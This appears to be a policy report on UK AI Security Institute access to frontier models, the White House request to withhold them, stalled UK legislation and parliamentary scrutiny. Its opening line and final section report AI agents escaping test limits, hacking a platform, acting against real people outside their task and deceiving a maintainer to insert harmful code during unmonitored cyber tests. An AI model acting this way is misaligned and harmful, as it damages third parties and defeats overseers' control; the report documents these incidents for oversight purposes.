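In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The letter concerned the companies' own safety practices and did not mention AISI's access. Within a week, the press reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

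### The withholding of models in autumn 2026

The US government had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign access to a model. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using the models. On 26 June the administration allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

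Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved partners. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement, which said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible.

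OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson later confirmed that AISI had tested the model before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The spokesperson did not describe the tests, so it is unclear whether they included the Zero Energy cyber range.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Jones and ITPro describe this as the first time the company had left AISI out. ITPro cites unnamed British officials who feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic gave no public reason. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but the statement quoted in the press did not mention Mythos 5.1.

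On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

The White House's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's report to two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. Stan adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

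The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws might find some in US government networks, and officials would want time to repair them. The official also said that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

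That last claim is hard to assess. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra does not contradict it, because American officials may have tested the model first. But if reviewing models first was already the policy, it is unclear why the White House needed to make a new request. The White House might have been stating an informal practice explicitly, or the official might have been presenting a new policy as an old one.

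On 25 September a British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. This strengthens the evidence, since officials of both governments had now described the request. Stan reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, that OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and that the White House did not reply to either. De Zoete, a named official, acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but only unnamed sources have described the request.

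It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed so far, and pointed to that model. The White House might have made the request before 1 September, or Anthropic might have acted on its own after its experience in June. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision, but Politico and Reuters both describe a request.

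OpenAI's response is even less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) suggests that AISI would not get to test the models launched on 22 September, but its evidence is Politico's account of the request, which does not establish whether AISI had seen those models before their launch. AISI can test the public version of a model once it is on sale, but that is too late to report problems before release.

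On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising the report, writes that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. Butcher also names Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's report and received no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

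A month later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This was better evidence of the reversal, because it showed that at least one of the two companies was sharing unreleased models again.

The 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give for the loss of access is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, not the time AISI went without models. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement 40 days before the Telegraph's report, while AISI may have missed nothing from OpenAI.

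### Would a British statute have made a difference?

In July 2025, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Mythos 5.1 is a difficult case for that approach because only American organisations could use it at launch, so British regulators had no point of use to regulate.

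Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, which would also have weakened many possible statutes. The simplest way for Britain to gain access to foreign models is to make testing a condition of selling them there. Companies that want British customers then have a reason to comply, even if their computers and most of their staff are elsewhere. But such a condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1.

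Parliament could have written a broader law requiring any developer that does business in Britain to submit all of its frontier models, wherever it releases them. Britain could enforce such a law by fining a company's British subsidiary or restricting its other sales, but it could not seize a model stored in the United States. The company would have to decide whether keeping its British business justified complying.

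A statute would have had more effect on models that companies do sell in Britain, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose an Act had required developers to give AISI two weeks with a model before selling it in Britain. An American company that finished its US review on 1 June could launch the model at home and give it to AISI that day, then launch in Britain on 15 June. The company would have complied with both the White House's request and the British Act, and AISI would have completed its test before British customers got the model. But an attacker in the United States could have used the model against a British hospital from 1 June, so the Act would not have given Britain the early warning it wants from AISI.

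The effect of a British legal duty would also depend on whether the US government makes a request or gives an order. If the White House made a request, a company could reply that British law left it no choice. If an American order conflicted with a British statute, the company would almost certainly obey the order, because the US government has power over its headquarters, staff and models. The June directive, for example, barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, which on its face would have included British testers.

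Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, where a British court can reach its managers and staff directly. But the US government could put pressure on DeepMind's American parent company.

A statute might also have changed the negotiations. If the Telegraph's account is right, AISI regained access because a minister persuaded the Trump administration to change its mind. A legal requirement could have strengthened Narayan's position by giving Britain something to enforce or offer to waive. It could also have provoked an administration that opposes binding rules for American developers. A British Act would probably not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, but it could have guaranteed that models like Opus 5.5 were tested before they went on sale in Britain.

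## The unfinished British plan for a law on frontier AI testing

Before winning the July 2024 general election, Labour promised a law on frontier AI. As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced one. Ministers do not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but their wording became vaguer. By October 2025 they were answering direct questions about binding powers for AISI without mentioning legislation.

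British ministers often consult the public on a planned law, and sometimes publish a draft, before they introduce a bill in Parliament. Both Houses then debate and amend the bill before it can become an Act. The plan for frontier AI appears to have stalled before any consultation, draft or bill, so the only sources for what it would contain are speeches, policy papers and answers to MPs and peers.

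### Labour's promises in 2024

While Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle proposed that companies be required to carry out safety tests under independent oversight and to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities. In February 2024 he said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

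Labour's election manifesto was less specific. Computer Weekly quotes its promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The quoted sentence did not state what those companies would have to do, and it did not mention testing or AISI.

The wording softened within two weeks of the election. Ministers write the King's Speech, which the monarch reads to Parliament, to set out the government's plans for the coming session. In *The King's Speech 2024*, delivered on 17 July, the government said it "will legislate" on employment rights, and named a bill. On AI, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, found just two mentions of AI in the government's briefing notes. The firm suggested that the legislation was not ready or that ministers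 wanted to consult further, although the technology department had already been working on a draft.

### The plan at its most definite

Kyle, by then technology secretary, gave more detail at a Financial Times conference in November 2024. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces part of the newspaper's report. Kyle said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", but a bill would make such agreements legally binding. The bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length public body, which works with some independence from ministers. Kyle wanted it to have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

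Reports differ on when the bill was due. According to the report on Slashdot, Kyle said that MPs would get it in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that it would come in the parliamentary session then under way, which has since ended without a bill. Both also reported that Kyle promised legislation within about a year.

Two weeks later Lord Vallance, then a technology minister, told the House of Lords that the government would introduce "new, binding requirements" for companies developing the most advanced models. The law would build on companies' voluntary commitments and strengthen AISI by "putting it on a statutory footing", but the government would first hold an "extensive consultation". When peers asked about mandatory safety testing, however, Vallance defended the voluntary model as "the correct one", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large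 Language Models and Generative AI* (2024).

These statements are hard to reconcile, because Kyle had said that the bill would make testing agreements binding, while Vallance seemed to want testing to remain voluntary. Vallance may have meant that companies would have other duties, such as reporting safety problems, which he called "an important thing to consider for the future". He may also have been defending the existing arrangement only until the law arrived. Neither account of the government's most important proposal came with a draft that could settle the matter.

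Kyle told lawmakers in December that developers would not face tougher conditions on safety testing under the planned law, according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024). He wanted broad legislation to avoid "over-regulation".

A law on those terms might have changed little in practice, because the Bletchley Park agreement did not specify which models would be tested or when. To create a duty that a court could enforce, the drafters would have had to decide which models to cover, when developers had to hand them over and for how long. Those choices would probably have made the code stricter, even if the government did not describe them that way.

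The government made its most precise commitment on 13 January 2025, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). This document responded to a plan for growing the AI industry that the government had commissioned from Matt Clifford. Clifford had recommended that the government continue to support and expand AISI. Ministers agreed and went further, promising to consult on legislation about the "critical risks" of the next generation of models. They also wrote that "the government intends to establish AISI as a statutory body."

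The response gave "Spring 2025" as the delivery date for this whole recommendation, which also covered AISI's funding. It is therefore unclear whether ministers expected to create the statutory body by then or only to start consulting. They did not mention any power for AISI to demand models, so even keeping the January promise in full would not necessarily have made testing compulsory.

### How the commitment faded

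Ministers answered three written questions about AISI's powers or compulsory testing in 2025, and the differences between their answers show the change most clearly. In the first, an MP asked whether the technology secretary would make testing before release mandatory. Clark replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" and deliver its manifesto commitment. Clark did not say whether the legislation would require testing, but the answer made clear that the government still planned a law.

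Ten days later, Clark answered a question about statutory powers for AISI without mentioning legislation. As the previous section described, Clark said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and attributed this view to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. But six months earlier, in its response to that plan, the government had said it intended to make AISI a statutory body.

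On 28 October Baroness Lloyd answered a similar question in the Lords about whether AISI would receive "binding regulatory functions". Lloyd accepted that the most advanced systems carried "distinct opportunities and risks", described AISI's research and repeated the point about existing regulators. She came closest to a promise when she said the government was "committed to ensuring the UK is prepared for the changes AI will bring".

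Regulating AI at the point of use means applying the law to whoever uses a system for a particular purpose. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, has to follow financial and equality law. The approach works best when a regulator already covers the activity. It is less suited to a model that could help an attacker break into many kinds of computer network, because the risk exists before anyone puts the model to a regulated use. Clark and Lloyd both referred only to "most" AI systems, which left room for a separate law on frontier models, but neither said the government still wanted one.

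In January 2026 a Liberal Democrat peer complained that 18 months had passed since the manifesto with "neither the promised consultation nor any draft legislation", according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. In May Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She argued that AISI's tests before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that some of those images were already illegal and that the government was having "ongoing conversations on further policy".

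Later in the same session, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but he did not mention a bill.

### Renewed pressure in September 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and inherited the unfulfilled promise of a law. The issue soon returned to Parliament because Anthropic decided not to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

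More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go well beyond compulsory testing and asked Burnham to support a proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

On 18 September The Guardian reported that the government's plans for compulsory testing had lapsed. The ministerial record is consistent with this, since the promised consultation had not appeared by January 2026 and ministers had stopped mentioning a law when asked about AISI's powers. The record also suggests that the government had never decided what a compulsory test would involve. Kyle wanted to make the existing agreements binding without adding to them, and Vallance had defended voluntary testing while promising a bill.

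Five days after The Guardian's report, Narayan replied to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, who had asked about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about regulation the previous week and enclosed an article he had published in The Times. He said the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, while "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

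This was slightly more open to legislation than the answers of 2025, but much weaker than the commitment of January that year. The government is keeping every option under consideration, including a law, but it has not decided to legislate or set a date for deciding.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI in October 2026, after a hearing with company representatives, former employees and AISI. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition criticism.

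The committee praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or of risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release;
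5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress;
10. inadequate protection for whistleblowers.

The committee wrote that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Anthropic had demonstrated this two months earlier. To be useful, a statutory power to require access would have to cover details that developers now control, such as which version is tested and for how long. Otherwise, a company could comply by providing a heavily restricted version for a few hours.

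Access before release may also come too late. The committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. A power that applied only when a company was about to launch a product would miss such dangers, so the gap on internal use and containment matters as well as the one on access.

The gap on safety evidence is that AISI currently has to look for problems itself. If the law required evidence before release, the developer would have to make the case that its model was safe enough. For example, a company that says its filters block almost every request for help with a cyber-attack would have to submit the tests behind that claim, including the attempts that got through. An independent evaluator could then repeat some of those tests and try new ones, which would address the committee's separate concern about verification.

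The committee calls what is missing "safety-proof evidence". That is a high standard, because no set of tests can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every situation. A law would therefore need to define how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence must be. The lack of such a definition is the first gap on the committee's list. Without one, a developer could submit hundreds of pages and officials would have no agreed way to decide whether they were enough.

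A power to restrict or halt deployment would settle disagreements between the government and a company over a model's safety. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in such cases. An official could restrict a release without halting it, for instance by allowing only vetted security firms to use the model while its developer repairs the safeguards for ordinary users.

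Neither step would work well once a developer had released a model's weights, because people can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. An order to the developer would not remove those copies. The committee was particularly concerned about the growing number of open-weight models from China, which are cheap and easy to adopt. It also acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. A power to stop a model would be strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access to British customers.

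### Why a regulator might be separate from AISI

The committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that companies' voluntary cooperation and AISI's access to talent had made its work possible. The committee wanted to protect and strengthen both. It also argued that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, must decide which risks society should accept.

This reasoning supports giving compulsory powers to a regulator separate from AISI. Developers may be more willing to discuss an unexpected weakness with researchers who cannot fine them or block their product. Researchers may also prefer studying new models to preparing enforcement cases. And AISI would have less reason to adjust its findings to justify past bans if another body had imposed them.

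Separation would only partly remove the difficulty. The regulator would need AISI's expertise, because few other public bodies can test a frontier model. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would soon treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator. Without any of AISI's findings, though, the regulator would have to repeat the tests or rely on the developer. An Act would need to specify which findings AISI must share, perhaps serious dangers but not early or uncertain results.

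The committee did not expect powers over individual models to be enough. It proposed considering five approaches together: targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. A general duty resembles British workplace safety law, under which employers must protect people from risks even where no detailed rule covers a particular machine. Such a duty could keep up with new models better than a list of required tests, but companies would be less certain what the law required.

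### The human rights committee's wider proposal

Another parliamentary committee had called for legislation two months earlier, to address different harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel and drawn equally from the two Houses, started its inquiry in July 2025. It held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026.

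That committee focused on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. Its examples included prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, facial recognition in public places and sexualised deepfakes. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

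The human rights committee challenged the government's point-of-use approach. It argued that large developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to find or prevent problems. A small employer that buys a tool for monitoring staff, for example, may be unable to check how the developer trained it. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on "those who are best able" to prevent harm. It also examined weaknesses in existing protections, including in how regulators evaluate and test products before they reach the market.

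The two committees agree that Britain needs new legislation and that developers should have legal duties, but their proposals would lead to different testing. *Guardrails for growth* would have officials focus mainly on whether a few very capable models could escape control or help someone carry out an attack. A human rights regulator would also need to examine ordinary systems that affect people's jobs, privacy or liberty. AISI is a natural source of expertise on the very capable models, but it is a poor fit for much of the work on ordinary systems because Kyle removed bias from its remit in 2025.

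A single Act could cover both, but it would take longer to write and would affect many more businesses than the "handful" in Labour's manifesto. A narrow Act on frontier testing would be easier to pass but would not address most of the human rights committee's recommendations.

The government had two months to reply to the human rights committee. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, says the reply was due by 14 November and had not yet appeared. By the same two-month convention, a reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due around 18 January 2027.

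### The government's position in December 2026

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of select committees. Three days earlier, attackers had disrupted the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham confirmed that AI tools had enabled the attack. He read out parts of a letter he had received over the weekend, in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI called this judgement highly uncertain. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes another passage, in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

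Burnham told MPs that AI companies themselves thought governments needed to intervene. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the four principles he set out for international agreement. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", must be able to check how developers manage the risks. And AI must be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it. The government published Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) that evening.

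Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, welcomed the principles, saying they echoed his committee's report. Both clearly cover incident reporting and independent checks. Experts placed inside companies could get a better view than AISI gets from a few days with a finished model. But Burnham did not propose a legal right of access or say who could step in if a developer refused. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that the principles should begin a conversation about "global guardrails".

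The government still relies on companies to cooperate. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) that Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and was "offering the expertise of the AI Security Institute" for independent evaluations, an offer they can decline. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could agree on a bill across departments, but the announcement did not give it that task.

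The announcement did promise one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government plans an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should also cover its own services. These measures could make AI-assisted attacks less damaging, but the government's description of the bill includes no requirement for developers to submit frontier models for testing.

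Burnham is mainly pursuing an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Most leading developers are American, which limits what a British Act can achieve alone, and an agreement that included the United States could address this. But an international agreement would not by itself change British law, so Burnham would still need Parliament to pass an Act if he wanted to legally require companies to let independent experts into their laboratories in Britain.

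## What Parliament has asked the UK institute to reveal

No Act requires AISI to report to Parliament. MPs and peers who want to know which models it has tested, or what it found, have to ask ministers, who can decline to answer. Since 2024 they have learned a good deal about some models, usually because AISI or a developer chose to publish. They have learned much less about refusals to give AISI access, and almost nothing about whether any company has rejected its advice.

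### How a unit inside a department answers to Parliament

Ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do. When an MP submits a written question about AISI, a minister signs the reply. AISI's staff are civil servants, so they speak on ministers' behalf when they give evidence to a committee. A director who thought a developer had behaved badly could not normally tell MPs without ministers' agreement.

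Select committees, small groups of MPs that usually follow a particular department, can examine a subject for longer. The government is expected to answer their recommendations but need not accept them. The House of Commons gives these committees the power to send for people and documents, though by convention ministers decide which civil servants attend and what they may disclose.

The reorganisation of July 2026 made it less clear which committee should examine AISI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee scrutinised the department that the government broke up. Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee scrutinises the new department of that name, but AISI is in the Cabinet Office. Both committees have continued to ask about AI safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both the new department and the Cabinet Office, and the science committee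 is also responsible for checking that policy across government rests on sound evidence.

AISI's spending appears in its department's annual accounts, which the National Audit Office audits. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, has to justify that spending to MPs. The accounts can show whether AISI spent its money properly, but they do not list the models it tested or the companies that refused it access.

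An Act that creates a public body can also require it to report. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, which must report to Parliament every year on the country's progress in cutting emissions, and the government must respond. The committee has this statutory role even though it cannot order anyone to cut emissions. If AISI had a similar duty, it would have to account for its testing every year, whether or not the year had gone well. An Act for AISI could also specify what the report had to include, such as the number of models that developers had withheld.

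### The requests of May 2024

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether AISI had received the new models developers were about to release and whether developers had made the changes AISI requested. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan replied that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models before and after deployment, but would not go into specifics. Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test an unreleased model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so.

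Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee turned these questions into formal requests in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. A senior official, Emran Mian, had told the committee that the government did not want to rely solely on companies' own tests, partly because of the commercial "rush to market". The committee agreed that independent testing mattered. It wrote that if AISI could not get unreleased models, this would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. By then, AISI had published results on five models, all already available to the public.

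The committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, describe the tests and summarise the findings. It asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change. It also asked which models AISI had been unable to obtain, and why. If a developer had refused access, the committee wanted the government to name the developer and give the developer's justification.

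The committee considered that a refusal would break the agreement reported from Bletchley Park. A breach would have been hard to establish because the published agreement did not specify models or dates. A company that had not handed over a model could say it was still negotiating.

Parliament dissolved for the general election two days after the report came out, so the new Labour government replied to it. The committee published the reply on 10 January 2025 as a special report, also called *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Governance of AI*, the government said AISI was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, to strengthen its role in leading voluntary work with developers.

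Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, adds that AISI was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment. This was the closest the government came to answering the questions about refused access, and it implies that 14 months after the Bletchley Park summit, AISI did not yet have all the agreements it wanted. Neither summary mentions a developer that had refused access or declined to make a change.

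Commercial confidentiality is a better reason for refusing some of these requests than others. Test results can reveal what an unreleased product can do, and describing a weak safeguard could help an attacker until the developer repairs it. But once a model is on sale, its name is public, and AISI had already named two models in its joint reports with the American institute. The argument is weakest when a company has refused access to a model, because the company has then given AISI no information about it to protect. The government might still have feared that naming the company would harm negotiations, but it could have said so openly without relying on commercial sensitivity.

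### What has become public since

By December 2026, AISI, ministers, developers and the press had between them answered some of the committee's requests:

| Request in May 2024 | Public by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models tested before release | Several names, including o1 and GPT-6 Astra, but no full list |
| Nature of the tests | Detailed reports on some models |
| Summary of findings | Results for some models, with gaps such as AISI's biology results for o1 |
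| Changes that developers made | General statements by ministers, and accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Changes that developers declined to make | Apparently nothing |
| Models AISI could not obtain, and why | Mythos 5.1, first reported by the press, with no explanation from Anthropic |

AISI has sometimes published quickly. It released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings on o1 13 days after that model's release. The Star also reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, so other governments had few independent results to rely on.

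Ministers have said much less about what developers changed. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. In April Narayan said its findings led to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. Neither answer gives a figure or an example, so MPs cannot tell how large the changes were.

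Anthropic and OpenAI have given more detail. In autumn 2025 they published accounts of their work with AISI and CAISI, describing how the institutes found weaknesses and the companies fixed them. AISI said both companies had given it deep access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Burges Salmon describes the collaborations as voluntary. The accounts are useful evidence that testing can improve a product, but each company decided what to include, and neither had much reason to publicise advice it had rejected.

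Even the number of models tested is hard to track. In October 2025 Narayan said AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The April 2026 answer gave the same figure, although AISI had continued testing in between. Both figures combine tests before and after release, but the committee had asked specifically about models tested before release.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 MPs and peers from several parties signed an open letter to Google DeepMind organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused the company of breaking its Seoul summit safety commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing. Google published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks after the release. The signatories also wanted the company to be clearer about the role outside testers, including government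 institutes, had played.

Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by AISI and other outside testers. Google thereby confirmed that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, but did not confirm that the testing took place before the model's release.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how strictly one reads the Seoul commitments. The science committee's 2024 report says 16 developers agreed that their approaches to safety would be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". A three-week delay defeats the purpose of telling people about a model's risks before they use it. But "appropriately" sets no deadline, and a company could argue that it met the commitment once the document appeared.

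In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI access to Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could obtain, because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

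Ministers soon departed from this policy. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons on 20 May that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, including with Anthropic over Mythos. Westminster Brief also reports that a minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of very few organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before their launch. In September, when reporters asked about the missing Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

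The government may have had good reasons to treat these cases differently. For example, Anthropic had already announced Mythos and Fable when ministers named them. But if ministers confirm access when they have it and decline to comment otherwise, an MP who gets no answer about a model cannot tell whether the developer refused access, AISI chose not to test the model, or the test is secret.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

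In summer 2026 AISI had a failure of its own to report. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system used for cyber tests. Staff found that some of the AI agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. They stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun these actions on 25 July.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) came out the following week, alongside a longer technical report. AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly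 avoided in several cases and that this had depended on people being careful.

AISI attributed the incident partly to its own decisions. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs, mistakes in the set-up made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

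AISI cautioned that the conditions were unusual and that it could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI admitted the agent's conduct went further than the institute had anticipated. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the incident was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is unlikely in AISI's case, since it spends much of its report on its own mistakes.

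The disclosure is also relevant to the argument about confidentiality, because it is evidence that AISI can publish awkward results without losing the companies' cooperation altogether. AISI published unwelcome findings about two companies' models, with names and numbers, while it was still investigating. It may have expected the story to come out anyway, since it had notified GitHub, where much of the conduct took place, and other affected parties. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release about a month later. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in the same week, but no public reporting connects that decision to the incident.

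Ministers gave Parliament a shorter account of the incident in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September that also covered incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026). The statement listed the kinds of actions agents had taken across all the cases, including breaking out of a test environment, which had not happened at AISI. An MP who read only the statement would have struggled to tell which actions took place in the government's own tests. The statement noted that AISI had published its results, but it did not name the models AISI had been testing or say how many runs had gone wrong.

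Narayan said that existing good practice, as advised by the National Cyber Security Centre, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This applied to AISI as well as the companies, so the minister was in effect telling Parliament that one part of government had not followed another's advice. Narayan added that AISI was tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and isolating agents more strongly.

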